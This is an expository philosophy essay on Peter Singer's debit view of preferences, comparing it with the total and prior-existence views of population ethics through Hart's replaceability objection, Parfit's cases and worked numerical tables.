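# Peter Singer's Debit View of Preferences and the Prior-Existence View

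## What do the total view and the prior-existence view say?

The debit view of preferences concerns the value of creating a desire and then satisfying it. In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer (2011) compared creating an unsatisfied preference to entering a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. If this is right, creating a being and satisfying its preferences adds no value through those preferences. Singer's assessment of this comparison has changed between editions of the book.

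The image is part of a longer dispute among utilitarians over whether it is good to bring more happy beings into the world. On the total view it is, but on the prior-existence view, the happiness a possible being would enjoy gives us no reason to create it. Singer found serious problems with both views.

### Pleasure, preferences and persons

Utilitarians judge acts by their consequences for everyone affected, but they disagree about which consequences matter. Hedonistic utilitarians look at pleasure and pain, while preference utilitarians look at how far an act satisfies or thwarts preferences. To have a preference, or desire, is to want something to be the case.

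Hedonistic and preference utilitarians object to killing for different reasons. Suppose a murderer kills a sleeping woman instantly and in secret. She feels nothing, so for a hedonistic utilitarian her plans for next year have no direct bearing on why the killing was wrong. The happiness she would have had does matter, and so would her neighbours' fear if they found out. A preference utilitarian can object more directly that the murderer thwarted her wish to go on living. On Singer's account, it makes no difference that she is not around afterwards to mind, because the wrong happens when the preference is thwarted.

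Singer uses "person" to mean a rational and self-aware being of any species. He takes the idea from John Locke, who defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times and places. A newborn baby is not a person in this sense, but some apes may be. One of Singer's examples is Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned American Sign Language. When shown her reflection and asked who it was, she signed "Me, Washoe."

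Singer calls beings that can feel but are not self-aware "merely conscious". A merely conscious animal may want a pain to stop, but it has no desires about the future, and the desires it does have do not last through sleep. From its own point of view, the animal that wakes up might as well be a new one. Killing it painlessly therefore thwarts no more of its desires than anaesthetising it would. Anyone who still objects to the killing has to appeal to something other than preferences, most obviously the pleasure the animal would have had.

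### Whose good counts

One can increase the amount of pleasure in the world by making lives more pleasant or by adding pleasant lives, and reduce it by making lives less pleasant or by ending pleasant lives. Singer reasons that if killing is bad because of the lost pleasure, then adding pleasant lives would seem to be good.

Defenders of the total view hold that we should maximise total utility, even when the best way to do so is to create beings who would not otherwise have existed. For a hedonistic utilitarian, total utility is total pleasure minus total pain. It makes no difference whether an extra unit of pleasure comes from improving an existing life or creating a new one. *Population Ethics*, on Utilitarianism.net, similarly defines the view as ranking populations by the total well-being they contain.

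On the prior-existence view, we should maximise the utility only of beings who exist or who will exist whatever we now decide. Despite the view's name, these beings need not exist yet, as Singer (2011) says expressly in *Taking Life*, a chapter of the third edition. A child whose birth next year does not depend on our decision counts as fully as its parents do. The view excludes both the pleasures and the pains of beings whose existence depends on the choice.

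"Whatever we now decide" can still be read in two ways, which Derek Parfit distinguished in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976). When comparing two acts, we might count everyone who will exist whichever of the two we choose (the looser reading), or only those who will exist whichever of all our options we choose (the stricter reading). Parfit imagined a woman who plans to conceive in a few months and needs treatment now if her child is to be healthy. The treatment will not change which child she has. On the looser reading the child's health counts, because the child will exist with or without the treatment. But she could also remain childless, so on the stricter reading the child's health gives her no reason to accept the treatment. Singer's 2011 wording is closer to the stricter reading, which is harder to defend.

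Hedonistic and preference utilitarians disagree about what a being's good consists in, but both still have to decide whose good to count. The total view and the prior-existence view are answers only to the second question.

### Where the distinction came from

Singer traces the distinction to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) asked whose happiness a utilitarian should take into account. He concluded that if people are happy on average, and that average does not fall as the population grows, utilitarians should want as many people as possible to enjoy that happiness. But he thought many utilitarians had overlooked the possibility that a larger population may leave each person less happy.

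The modern debate took shape around the philosopher Jan Narveson, who found the total view repugnant and looked for a form of utilitarianism that avoids it. Parfit reports that Narveson rejected "impersonal" principles such as "we ought to increase happiness" and wanted a "person-affecting" one, for instance that it is better to do what affects people for the better. Such a principle avoids the total view only if conceiving someone does not count as affecting him for the better. Parfit granted this assumption for the sake of argument, but warned that without it the person-affecting principle might lead back to the total view.

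Singer at first defended a view of this kind in a paper to which Parfit was replying. In the second edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (1993) explains that he later replaced Parfit's term "person-affecting" with "prior existence" because the view does not refer specifically to persons as distinct from other sentient creatures. Given what Singer means by "person", the old label would have suggested that the view excluded mice and newborn babies.

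### The happy child and the miserable child

Singer tests both views on a couple deciding whether to have children. Children would interrupt their careers and stop their backcountry hiking for some years, but would also bring them joy. Singer stipulates that these effects balance out, as do the effects on everyone else. Any child they have will probably enjoy its life. Should they count that enjoyment as a significant reason to have the child?

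On the total view they should, though Singer doubts that many couples would. On the prior-existence view they need not, since the child will exist only if they decide to have it. So far the prior-existence view fits better with what most people think.

In a second case, any child the couple conceives will inherit a genetic defect, live in misery and die before its second birthday. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to conceive this child knowingly. Philosophers use the term "procreative asymmetry" for the combined judgement that it is wrong to create a miserable child but there is no duty to create a happy one.

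Suppose the couple's own welfare is 100 whatever they do, a happy child's life would be worth 60, and a miserable child's life would be worth minus 60. On the total view, having the happy child raises the sum to 160 and having the miserable child lowers it to 40. The reason for having the happy child is then exactly as strong as the reason against having the miserable one, so the asymmetry disappears. On the prior-existence view, the sum is 100 in every case, and the asymmetry disappears because the miserable child's suffering doesn't count.

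A defender of the prior-existence view might reply that conceiving the miserable child is not wrong in itself, but that once the child exists, its suffering counts and we ought to end its life. Singer calls this the best available answer but thinks it is poor. It implies that a couple does nothing wrong by conceiving a child they know they will be obliged to kill. The reply is even harder to defend where euthanasia is a crime, because the parents may then have overriding reasons to leave the child alive. On this view, they would have done nothing wrong in conceiving the child even if they foresaw that it would suffer for decades.

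Singer's early paper relied on side-effects here, on the ground that having to kill an infant tends to be bad for other people. Parfit rebutted that defence in a footnote, with a case in which a hospital will keep the child alive and studying it will slightly advance medical research. The side-effects may then be good on balance, and the prior-existence view offers nothing else to weigh against them. This objection seems decisive against the view as it stands. A defender of the view would need a principled reason why a possible child's suffering counts when its happiness does not, and the debit image is partly Singer's attempt to supply one.

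### Parfit's two women

Another of Parfit's examples raises the same problem without involving a miserable life. In Singer's 2011 retelling, a woman who is three months pregnant learns that her fetus has a defect that will make the child's life significantly worse, though still well worth living. A pill with no side effects would cure the defect, but she refuses to take it. A second woman is about to stop using contraception when her doctor tells her that, because of a temporary condition, any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same defect, in this case with no cure. If she waits three months, her child will be healthy, but she does not wait.

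Most people judge that both women act wrongly, and equally wrongly if waiting is no harder than swallowing a pill. Yet only the child whose mother refused the pill has a complaint, because she would have been better off had her mother taken it. Had the other mother waited three months, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, and the child she actually had, whose life is worth living, would never have existed.

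Parfit argued that a child conceived later would be a different person, whether identity depends on the particular cells someone grew from or on sufficient similarity. Even on the similarity view, the later child would be as unlike the earlier one as ordinary siblings are.

A defender of the prior-existence view can therefore criticise the woman who refuses the pill, at least if we take it as settled that she will carry the pregnancy to term. The defender cannot object on the child's behalf to the woman who will not wait, because each possible child's existence depends on her decision. To explain what she did wrong, we have to compare the life she created with the one she could have created, and Singer concludes that this means giving up the prior-existence view for the total view "or something closer to it".

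The last phrase is an important hedge. One child is born in either case, so we cannot use the example to decide whether two happy children are better than one. Parfit considered a principle that gives the right advice here without the total view, namely that we should not make "the resulting people" worse off than the resulting people would otherwise have been, even if they would be different people. He thought it something of a cheat, since it implies that the woman affected "her child" for the worse, which is not true of the child she actually has. The principle also needs further revision before it gives definite advice about choices that affect how many people will exist, and population policy is mostly about such choices.

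Because some readers are unsure about the case of the two women, Singer adds one on the scale of climate policy. If we go on burning the cheapest fuel, we and our grandchildren will live slightly better, and people some centuries from now will live much worse, though their lives will still be worth living. Energy policy also changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so over a couple of centuries it changes who is born. The prior-existence view does cover future people who will exist whatever we decide, but in long-range decisions there are very few of them.

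### Stephen's pig

If possible lives count, a new life might make up for one that has been taken. Leslie Stephen gave this idea its best-known form in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896), while mocking vegetarians. "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," he wrote, since there would be no pigs if nobody ate pork. On this argument, the meat-eater takes one pig's life, but the same demand for meat gives life to the next pig, which makes up for the loss.

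Singer calls this the replaceability argument. Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, defines a being as replaceable if it can be permissible to kill it painlessly, provided that one also causes another to exist whose life would contain at least as much of what is good for individuals as the victim's *remaining* life would have contained. So the replacement for an old pig need only have as much good in its whole life as the old pig would have had in its last few months.

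A hedonistic utilitarian who holds the total view has to accept the replaceability argument in principle. Singer says that on this combination of views, sentient beings are like receptacles for something valuable, and it does not matter if one breaks so long as another can hold the contents and none gets spilt. He warns against taking the comparison too literally, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist apart from the being who feels it. On the prior-existence view the argument fails, because an existing pig that is killed loses its future, and the pleasures of a pig not yet conceived cannot offset that loss.

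Singer thinks the argument does little to justify eating meat. It cannot justify factory farming, where the animals' lives are more a burden to them than a benefit. If adding happy lives is good, perhaps we should make way for enormous numbers of happy mice. If happy people are somehow better than happy mice, then in most places we could feed more people on plants than on meat. The argument would also apply to human beings at the same mental level as the animals. Singer imagines a trade in cloned organ donors, modified so that their minds never develop past infancy, who are treated kindly and then killed. Someone reasoning like Stephen could say that the demand for organs benefits the clones most of all, since they would not exist without it.

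These points are awkward for people who want to use the argument, but they don't refute its central step. Henry Salt, an early defender of animal rights who answered Stephen in *The Philosopher and the Pig*, rejected that step. He said we should never argue "as if from the abyss of the nonexistent". But we have to do something very similar to criticise the woman who would not wait. Singer infers that anyone who does criticise her is a step closer to accepting replaceability. It is only a step, because choosing which of two children to conceive kills nobody, and one could care about the quality of future lives while denying that a new life ever makes up for a death.

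Singer wanted to deny that persons are replaceable. A person usually wants to go on living, and a preference utilitarian can say that death thwarts this desire and that the birth of somebody else does not make up for it. This argument faces a difficulty because the new person will also have desires and will satisfy many of them.

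## Why did Singer say that creating a preference opens a debit?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised this difficulty in his review of the first edition of *Practical Ethics* in the *New York Review of Books* on 15 May 1980. He pointed out that preference utilitarians, like classical (hedonistic) utilitarians, are trying to maximise a total. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's wish to go on living, he asked, why can't "new preferences created to take their place" outweigh it too?

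Suppose we kill Anna, who wants to live, and bring about the birth of Ben, who will want to live just as much and will get his wish. We have thwarted one strong desire and satisfied another equally strong one. If only the total matters, the exchange seems to make things neither better nor worse, and persons would be as replaceable as Stephen's pigs. If Ben wants to live slightly more than Anna did, we even seem to have done some good.

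Singer answered in a letter that the same paper printed on 14 August 1980, which he calls his "initial response" in the notes to the second edition of his book. The answer mattered more by the time that edition came out in 1993. Singer had earlier suggested, tentatively, that utilitarians might apply the total view to merely conscious beings and the prior-existence view to persons. Ingmar Persson (1995) reports in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* that Singer dropped this suggestion in the new preface. He now thought that preference utilitarianism distinguishes sharply enough between the two kinds of being for a single version of utilitarianism to cover both. If Hart was right, preference utilitarianism does not distinguish between them sharply enough for that.

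### The reply to Hart

Singer agrees with Hart that preference utilitarianism tells us to maximise the satisfaction of preferences, and that one person's preferences can outweigh another's. But he denies that satisfying a preference we have just created counts in the same way as satisfying an existing one. He calls creating a preference and then satisfying it a "package deal", which he thinks we have to evaluate separately.

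Singer uses a test that is central to his kind of utilitarianism and that he took from R. M. Hare, his mentor at Oxford. We judge an act by imagining ourselves in the place of those it affects and giving their preferences the weight we would give our own. In *Comments on: Taking Life: Animals*, Singer (2011) explained to the philosopher R. G. Frey that by preferences he means the desires we would have if we were fully informed and thinking calmly, which may differ from the ones we report. So a thirsty man's wish to drink from a glass he doesn't know is poisoned would give us no reason to hand it to him.

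In the 2011 edition, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A preference utilitarian should satisfy preferences as far as possible, but this leaves open how to count a preference that exists only because we created it.
2. When we imagine being someone with an unsatisfied preference, we want it satisfied, other things being equal, because wanting this is just what it is to have the preference. So satisfying an existing preference is good.
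3. When we ask whether we would like to acquire a new preference that we could then satisfy, we find that it depends on the preference.
4. In the cases where we say yes, the new preference is a means to something we already want.
5. Where the new preference serves nothing we already want, we see no value in acquiring it, even if we are sure of satisfying it.
6. Creating a preference and then satisfying it is therefore in itself neither good nor bad.
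7. So creating and satisfying new preferences cannot make up for thwarting an existing one.

The claim that we want our existing preferences satisfied is nearly true by definition, so it is hard to reject. The claim about new preferences is less secure, because whether we see a point in having a preference can depend on when we are asked. A woman who has never heard an opera may see no point in coming to love opera, but ten years later she may be very glad that she does. Singer takes the standpoint of someone who does not have the preference yet. This seems natural when we are deciding whether to acquire one, but it is a choice, and the argument would look weaker from the standpoint of someone who already has the preference.

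### Appetite and thirst

Two of Singer's examples look at first like counterexamples to his conclusion. People who know they will eat well in the evening may go for a walk beforehand to make sure they have a good appetite. People also take supposed aphrodisiacs when they expect to be able to satisfy the desire. In both cases they deliberately create a desire in order to satisfy it, and nobody thinks they are foolish.

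Singer explains these cases by the pleasure involved. A good dinner is more enjoyable to someone who is hungry, and most people would like more enjoyment whether or not they are hungry. So the walker works up an appetite to get something he already wanted before he set out. The example doesn't support the idea that he is better off simply for having formed and satisfied another desire.

Singer uses thirst as a contrasting example. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water in the house. Thirst, he says, is "more like a privation", and people don't want privations even when they can easily end them.

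Hunger is as much a privation as thirst, so the kind of bodily need can't explain the difference between the cases. Thirst can also be welcome. McMahan, a longtime squash and tennis player, says that drinking water can be intensely pleasurable if one is dehydrated enough. A player who put off drinking until after the match for the sake of that pleasure would be doing much the same as Singer's walker. This partly supports Singer's diagnosis. Whether the same desire is worth acquiring can depend on how much we will enjoy satisfying it, so the mere fact that it will be satisfied does not seem to explain why we welcome the desire.

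But the thirst example doesn't clearly show neutrality either. If someone offered to make us thirsty for an hour and then give us water, most of us would refuse. On its face, our refusal suggests that the package is bad, which is a stronger conclusion than Singer wants. He can reply that we also have a standing wish to avoid discomfort, which an hour of thirst thwarts, and that the water doesn't undo that hour. This seems right, but it means that each of his examples involves something besides creating and satisfying a preference, namely pleasure in the case of the appetite and discomfort in the case of thirst.

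Imagine a pill that would give you the wish that a certain railway station in Peru have an even number of floor tiles. It does have an even number, but you will never learn this, and the wish will never cause you any pleasure or worry. Taking the pill would give you one more satisfied preference. I expect few people would see any reason to take it, and to that extent the case favours Singer. But the wish is so idle that someone might think satisfying it has no value even if you had always had it.

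Singer concludes that creating and satisfying a preference is "in itself neither good nor bad". This could mean that doing both never has value of its own, and is welcome or unwelcome only because of other preferences. Or it could mean only that the value varies, because satisfying some new desires is good in itself and satisfying others is not. The appetite and thirst examples fit both readings. Singer's argument requires the first, which he supports by explaining every favourable case as a means to something we wanted anyway. His argument therefore depends on that explanation, which he tests on very few desires.

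### The ledger

Singer introduces the ledger only after drawing this conclusion. He says, cautiously, that we "might think of" a new, unsatisfied preference as a debit. In the second edition, Singer (1993) called the image the "moral ledger model" and decided that it "will not do" without some modification. He added that even the modified version was a metaphor that readers should not take too literally. In 2011 he called it the debit view and kept it alongside a second kind of value.

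Singer spoke of a debit and not just a zero because he wanted to explain the procreative asymmetry. If we create a child whose preferences we cannot satisfy, we run up debits that we cannot cancel, but if we can satisfy them, the account returns to where it began.

In Singer's ledger, a new preference creates a debt with no matching asset, unlike a loan, which also gives the borrower money. Someone who regarded a new interest in astronomy as a kind of gift would want to record a credit as well. The metaphor cannot show that this person is mistaken, because it rests on the assumption that acquiring a preference is worth nothing in itself.

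The debit view goes beyond the claim that we should satisfy existing preferences, as a numerical example shows. Suppose that satisfying a preference, once someone has it, makes things better by 10. At least three ways of keeping accounts are consistent with this.

| Way of counting | No preference created | Created and satisfied | Created and thwarted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Credits only | 0 | +10 | 0 |
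| Credits and debits | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Debits only (the debit view) | 0 | 0 | −10 |

In every row, satisfying the preference is better by 10 than thwarting it. So we can't learn which row is correct by putting ourselves in the place of someone with an unsatisfied preference and finding that we want it satisfied. To choose between the rows, we have to compare having a satisfied preference with never having had the preference. The appetite and thirst examples are meant to provide this comparison.

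The answer to Hart's question depends on which row we choose. Killing Anna thwarts a wish that she would otherwise have satisfied, which is a loss of 10 on any of the three ways of counting. If we count only credits, one new person with an equally strong and satisfied wish to live makes up for the loss. If we count both credits and debits, it takes two. If we count only debits, no number of new people can make up for it through their satisfied preferences, because each adds zero. Even then, persons may not be safe from replacement, since new people may bring other kinds of value into the world.

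The table also shows that the ledger combines two claims that we can assess separately. The first is that creating and satisfying a preference is neutral. The second is that creating a preference and leaving it unsatisfied is worse than never creating it. A person who counts both credits and debits accepts the second claim but rejects the first. Such a person can think it a great misfortune to be full of frustrated desires without agreeing that satisfying a desire only cancels a debit.

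The neutrality claim does imply the loss claim for anyone willing to rank satisfied, thwarted and absent preferences on a single scale. If having a satisfied preference is no better than having none, and having a thwarted one is worse than having a satisfied one, then having a thwarted one must be worse than having none. The neutrality claim is therefore the one that needs defending.

Singer applies the idea of loss even to cruel desires. In his reply to Frey, he says that at the most fundamental level every desire counts, "horrible as it may sound", including a sadist's desire to torture. On this view, if we create a sadist and then prevent him from hurting anyone, we leave a debit that we could have avoided by not creating him. We should still stop him, because his victims would suffer far more from torture than he would from frustration. Singer adds that in everyday decisions we should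 give such desires no weight at all.

Debits can also be outweighed. Leslie Francis, commenting on the extract that Singer published online in 2011, complained that he had not explained how the debit view "actually works". For a utilitarian, she said, greater credits should surely be able to override a debit. Singer agreed. But if we use only the bottom row of the table, it is not obvious what a credit could be, since no entry there is above zero. Presumably it is the improvement we make by satisfying a preference that would have existed anyway. If so, saving ten people who want to live can outweigh thwarting one person's wish to live, but creating ten people and satisfying their wish to live cannot. This keeps Hart's premise that preferences can outweigh one another but blocks his conclusion.

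Thirst fits the bottom row well. Nothing is wrong with not being thirsty, thirst is unpleasant, and drinking usually returns us to about where we were before. The same is true of wanting to scratch an itch or get out of the cold. It is much less clearly true of wanting to learn the violin. Someone who takes up the violin at forty acquires many new wishes and satisfies some of them, and she doesn't seem to have spent those years just getting back to where she started. Singer could reply that she already wanted an interesting life and that the violin was a means to it. That may be right, but the thirst example doesn't show it. The example supports neutrality only for desires that resemble privations, and Singer would need a separate argument for other desires. McMahan rejects the debit view as a general account of preferences but accepts it for desires like thirst.

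### "The experience as a whole"

In the second edition, Singer wrote that our response to a new desire depends on whether "the experience as a whole will be desirable or undesirable". Persson says in a note that Singer sounds here as though he has classical utilitarianism in mind, and that this statement is hard to reconcile with the ledger.

Persson has a point. If we judge the package by the whole experience of wanting something and getting it, some packages have a value well above zero, such as a long walk followed by a good dinner. A classical utilitarian would say that the pleasure makes them good. In Singer's ledger, the new appetite opens a debit and the dinner cancels it, with no obvious way to record that the evening was good overall.

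The 2011 text suggests how Singer could explain why the walk was worth taking. Singer writes there that the experience has to be desirable "in terms of other longstanding preferences we may have". Suppose the walker has wanted all day to enjoy his evening, and this preference counts as a debit of 10. The walk gives him an appetite, which adds a debit of 5. Dinner then cancels both debits. Without the appetite, dinner would have bored him and the debit of 10 would have remained. The walk was worth taking because it helped to cancel the earlier debit, though creating and satisfying the appetite added no value in itself.

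I think this amendment makes the two passages consistent. But it makes pleasure valuable in these cases only because people want it, and some readers will object that we want to enjoy our dinner because enjoyment is good. The amendment also makes the value of a new desire depend on the desires that someone already has, and a person who does not exist yet has none.

### Applying the test to possible people

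Singer's examples are all about existing people who might acquire one more desire, but Hart's objection was about creating new people with new desires. To extend his reasoning to Hart's case, Singer has to say what happens when we try to put ourselves in the place of someone who may never exist.

Hare had used the same test to reach a very different conclusion in *Abortion and the Golden Rule* (1975). He argued that those of us who enjoy our lives are glad to have been born. If we should treat others as we are glad to have been treated, then other things being equal, we have a reason not to end a pregnancy that would lead to someone who enjoys being alive. As Singer presents the argument, it assumes that no other child will replace the first, so ending the pregnancy will leave fewer people who enjoy being alive.

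Singer answers that imagining ourselves as existing beings whom our act will affect is significantly different from imagining ourselves as beings who might not exist at all, because the first involves satisfying existing preferences and the second involves creating them. He compares this to thirst, which is a reason to give someone water but not a reason to make people thirsty so that we can offer them some. Similarly, he argues, we are not obligated to create possible people just because they would be able to satisfy most of their preferences.

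The comparison does not fully answer Hare's argument. A thirsty man is glad of the water, but he is unlikely to be glad that somebody made him thirsty. The people Hare has in mind are glad that they exist, desires and all, like the woman with the season ticket looking back on how she came to love opera. If their gladness counts, there is something to be said for creating people like them. Singer has to hold that it does not count when we are deciding whether they will exist, and the thirst example can't establish this because thirsty people are not usually glad to be thirsty.

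Hare's approach has its own problems for anyone who hopes to protect existing beings from replacement. Singer points out that the same reasoning could justify bringing animals into existence to live happily before we slaughter them painlessly. People who reject Stephen's defence of bacon therefore have a reason to resist Hare's argument, though this does not show where the argument goes wrong.

Singer's test also doesn't fully support his ledger. An existing person who is asked whether she would like a new desire can consult what she already wants and answer that it would make no difference to her, but a possible person has no wants to consult. We might conclude that creating and satisfying a possible person's desires has a value of exactly zero, as on the debit view, or we might equally conclude that the test yields no result in her case. Singer admitted in 2011 that taking account of the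 interests of merely possible beings goes beyond the "original minimalist idea" of a preference utilitarianism based on universalising our own preferences.

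## How does the debit view differ from the total and prior-existence views?

Singer states all three views in words, but they are easier to compare as sums. The formulas below are a reconstruction, not his own notation. Each scores an outcome by the preferences in it. Let S be the combined strength of the preferences that end up satisfied, and U the combined strength of those that do not, counting everyone who ever lives. Let S₀ and U₀ be the same sums for only those beings whose existence does not depend on the choice.

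- Debit view: value = −U
- Total view: value = S − U
- Prior-existence view: value = S₀ − U₀

Singer's 1993 definitions of the total and prior-existence views, which Persson quotes in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, are about pleasure and pain. This section replaces pleasure with satisfied preferences and pain with unsatisfied ones, so that the formulas for all three views measure the same kind of thing. The formulas leave out any value that does not consist in satisfying preferences.

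### Three possible beings

Suppose we can create one of three beings, or none, and our choice affects nobody else. Each being would have 100 preferences, all of strength 1. The first would satisfy all of them, the second 95 and the third only 20.

| Preferences satisfied | Debit view | Total view | Prior-existence view |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0 | +100 | no entry |
| 95 of 100 | −5 | +90 | no entry |
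| 20 of 100 | −80 | −60 | no entry |

Creating nobody scores 0 on both the debit view and the total view. On the total view, we therefore have a reason to create the first or second being and a reason not to create the third. On the debit view, creating the first is neutral and creating either of the others makes things worse. The prior-existence view assigns no score to any of them, because whether they exist depends on our choice.

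We should compare the numbers only within a column. Satisfying one more preference raises the total view's score by 2, because it removes a minus and adds a plus, but raises the debit view's score by only 1. So although the third being scores −80 on the debit view and −60 on the total view, this does not mean that the debit view counts more heavily against creating it.

The debit view is distinct from the prior-existence view, although on both views the first being's 100 satisfied preferences give us no reason to create it. The prior-existence view ignores those preferences because they belong to a being that would exist only if we created it, whereas the debit view counts them but gives them a total value of zero. The two views therefore disagree about the third being. Its 80 frustrated preferences are a reason not to create it on the debit view, but the prior-existence view ignores them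 too. McMahan makes the same point about an extreme case, a being whose every desire would unavoidably be frustrated. A preference utilitarian who held the prior-existence view would not count those desires as a reason against creating it.

The debit view also differs from the other two when nobody new is created. In the blog post *Empty universe* (2011), the philosopher Jean Kazez imagines using a trick to give you a burning desire for marshmallows and then letting you eat plenty of them. You exist whether or not the trick is used, so on the prior-existence view your satisfied desire counts as +1, as it does on the total view. On the debit view it counts as 0. Kazez doubts that we want to call the result positively good and presents the debit view as an alternative.

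The prior-existence view is about whose preferences count, while the debit view is about how to score them. The debit formula covers everyone who ever lives, as the total view does. Someone could also combine the debit view's scoring with the prior-existence view's scope, which gives the formula −U₀. That person would be neutral about the marshmallows but would also have no objection to creating the third being.

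The debit view and the total view rank outcomes the same way more often than the table suggests. Let T be the combined strength of all preferences, satisfied or not, so that T = S + U. The total view's score, S − U, equals T − 2U. If our choice does not affect which preferences people have, T stays the same, and the outcome with the highest S − U is the one with the lowest U. A doctor with one dose of painkiller and two patients in pain should therefore make the same choice under either view, as long as the dose does not change what anyone goes on to want. The rankings can differ only when a choice changes T, by creating beings or by changing what existing beings want. This is why Singer could agree with Hart that we should maximise the satisfaction of preferences and still resist Hart's conclusion about new preferences.

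A defender of the total view might also think that frustration is much worse than satisfaction is good. Suppose it takes 19 satisfied preferences to make up for one frustrated preference of the same strength. The second being's score is then 95 − (19 × 5) = 0, so creating it is neutral, but the first being still scores +100. As long as satisfaction has some positive weight, giving frustration more weight does not lead to the debit view, because a being with satisfied preferences and no frustrated ones still scores above zero.

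### The two children again

The table gives a numerical example of the explanation of the procreative asymmetry that Singer gave in the 2011 edition. The first being in the table corresponds to the happy child and the third to the miserable one. Creating the happy child scores 0, which Singer calls "ethically neutral", and creating the miserable child scores −80, which makes it wrong if nothing outweighs the debit.

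The debit view reaches both verdicts while counting every preference of either possible child in the same way. This improves on the prior-existence view, whose defenders had no principled way to count a possible child's suffering but not its happiness.

The scoring might still seem chosen to produce the verdicts. *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a separate reason for it, namely that interests give us reasons "for their satisfaction, not for their existence over their nonexistence". This might support the asymmetry between the happy child and the miserable child. If we do not have either child, there is no child with an unmet interest. If we have the happy child and it gets everything it wants, it has no unmet interests either. Somebody has interests that we have failed to meet only if we have the miserable child.

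This helps explain why someone might find the debit view natural, but it will not persuade a defender of the total view. She can point out that the happy child would have 100 satisfied preferences, which we overlook if we consider only unmet interests. Under the post's principle, these satisfied preferences do not count in favour of creating the child, but that is what she and Singer disagree about.

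Singer's explanation also depends on the happy child getting everything it wants. Real children are more like the second being, whose score of −5 leads to what Singer regards as the only serious objection to the view.

On the debit view, creating a happy person can also leave a larger debit than creating a miserable child. Singer describes the miserable child as one "most of whose preferences we will be unable to satisfy", which describes a proportion. But in a ledger we add up debits, and a child who dies before its second birthday has had much less time to form desires than someone who lives to eighty. Suppose the child has 1,000 desires and 800 are frustrated, while a happy person has 50,000 and 2,500 are frustrated. If all these desires are equally strong, creating the happy person leaves about three times as large a debit as creating the miserable child.

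Singer can reply that the desires are not equally strong. An infant's desire for severe pain to stop is presumably far stronger than most desires that go unsatisfied in a happy life, such as the wish for a sunnier holiday. This seems right, and with suitable weights the miserable child's debit will be larger. But the explanation of the asymmetry then depends on how we measure the strength of a desire, and Singer does not say how to do that.

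### The two women again

The debit view also explains why the woman who refuses the pill and the woman who will not wait act equally wrongly. Suppose a healthy child would satisfy 95 of its 100 preferences and a child with the defect would satisfy 80. Each woman has a child with a balance of −20 when she could have had one with a balance of −5. Singer (2011) objects that neither woman needed to create a child "likely to have a larger negative balance" than the child she could have had. This objection applies equally to both women, even though the pill would have helped the same child and waiting would have produced a different one.

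On the total view the scores are +90 and +60, so each woman makes things worse by 30. The debit and total views agree here because there are 100 preferences whichever child is born, so T does not change. The prior-existence view again gives grounds to fault only the woman who refuses the pill.

In the 1993 edition, Singer explained the case by comparing a life to a journey. Each woman sends out a traveller with poorer prospects than another she could have sent. He added that we can say this without accepting an obligation to have more children. The debit view doesn't imply such an obligation either. One child who satisfies 95 preferences leaves a debit of 5, and two such children leave a debit of 10, so their preferences give us no reason to prefer the larger family. The debit view can therefore compare different possible children, as the total view does, without implying that a larger number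 of satisfied people is better.

But the explanation works only if the defect leads to more frustrated desires. Suppose instead that it limits what the child comes to want, so that the child has 60 preferences and satisfies 57. On the debit view, this child's balance is −3 and the healthy child's is −5, so the woman did slightly better by not waiting. On the total view she still did worse, because this child scores +54 and the healthy child +90. Singer's word "likely" leaves room for such exceptions, but this one is awkward because most people would think that a condition that narrows a child's life this way is a reason to wait.

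Singer might answer that we should count the desires the child would have if she were fully informed. If she understood what she was missing, she might want much more, and her debit would be larger. This answer may work for some conditions, but it is less convincing when the condition also removes the capacity to understand or care about the missing activities.

Singer applies the same explanation to energy policy, saying that if we keep burning the cheapest fuel we will leave larger negative balances than if we stop. This is true if roughly the same number of people will live either way. But suppose that a clean-energy policy leads to 5 billion future people with a balance of −5 each, and cheap fuel to only 1 billion with a balance of −20 each. The combined balances are −25 billion and −20 billion, so on the debit view cheap fuel is better for future people as a whole, though each of them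 is worse off. On the total view, clean energy is better, by 450 billion to 60 billion. So the debit view supports Singer's conclusion only if we add an assumption about population, and climate policy may well affect how many people there are.

### What goes into the ledger

The formula −U is more precise than Singer's metaphor, but we cannot calculate U until we have settled several matters that he leaves open.

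We first need a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Someone's ranking of her own desires shows which she cares about more, but not whether her strongest desire is stronger than her neighbour's. Some theorists hoped to make such comparisons using "extended preferences", which are preferences between being one person in that person's circumstances and being another person in hers. John Broome argues in Fehige and Wessels's collection *Preferences* (1998) that this does not work for anyone who holds that preferences provide only an ordering. If he is right, a preference utilitarian needs another source of information about strength. The total view has the same problem, since it also adds up preferences.

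We also have to decide whether it matters how long a desire goes unsatisfied. The formula so far counts only whether a preference is satisfied in the end. We could instead multiply the strength of each desire by the number of years it stays unsatisfied. Compare two people who each have ten desires of strength 1. Maria satisfies each of hers after three years. Tom satisfies nine of his immediately, but lives with the tenth for twenty years and never satisfies it.

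| | Waiting ignored | Waiting counted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maria | 0 | −30 |
| Tom | −1 | −20 |

Maria's life has the better balance if we ignore waiting, but Tom's does if we count it. Singer's statement that satisfaction "merely cancels out the debit" suggests that we should ignore it, since a cancelled debit leaves nothing behind. His comparison with thirst suggests that we should count it, because someone who was thirsty for a day had a worse time than someone who was thirsty for a minute, even if both end up with enough water. Kazez expresses both ideas in *Empty universe*, writing that making you want marshmallows is "actually bad", but that feeding you marshmallows can cancel it out.

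If we do count waiting as a debit, Singer loses half of his explanation of the asymmetry. Even a child who eventually gets everything she wants will have waited for some of it, so creating her will count as negative. To keep creating a happy child neutral, he should say that waiting isn't bad in itself, or that it matters only when it thwarts some other desire, such as the desire not to be uncomfortable.

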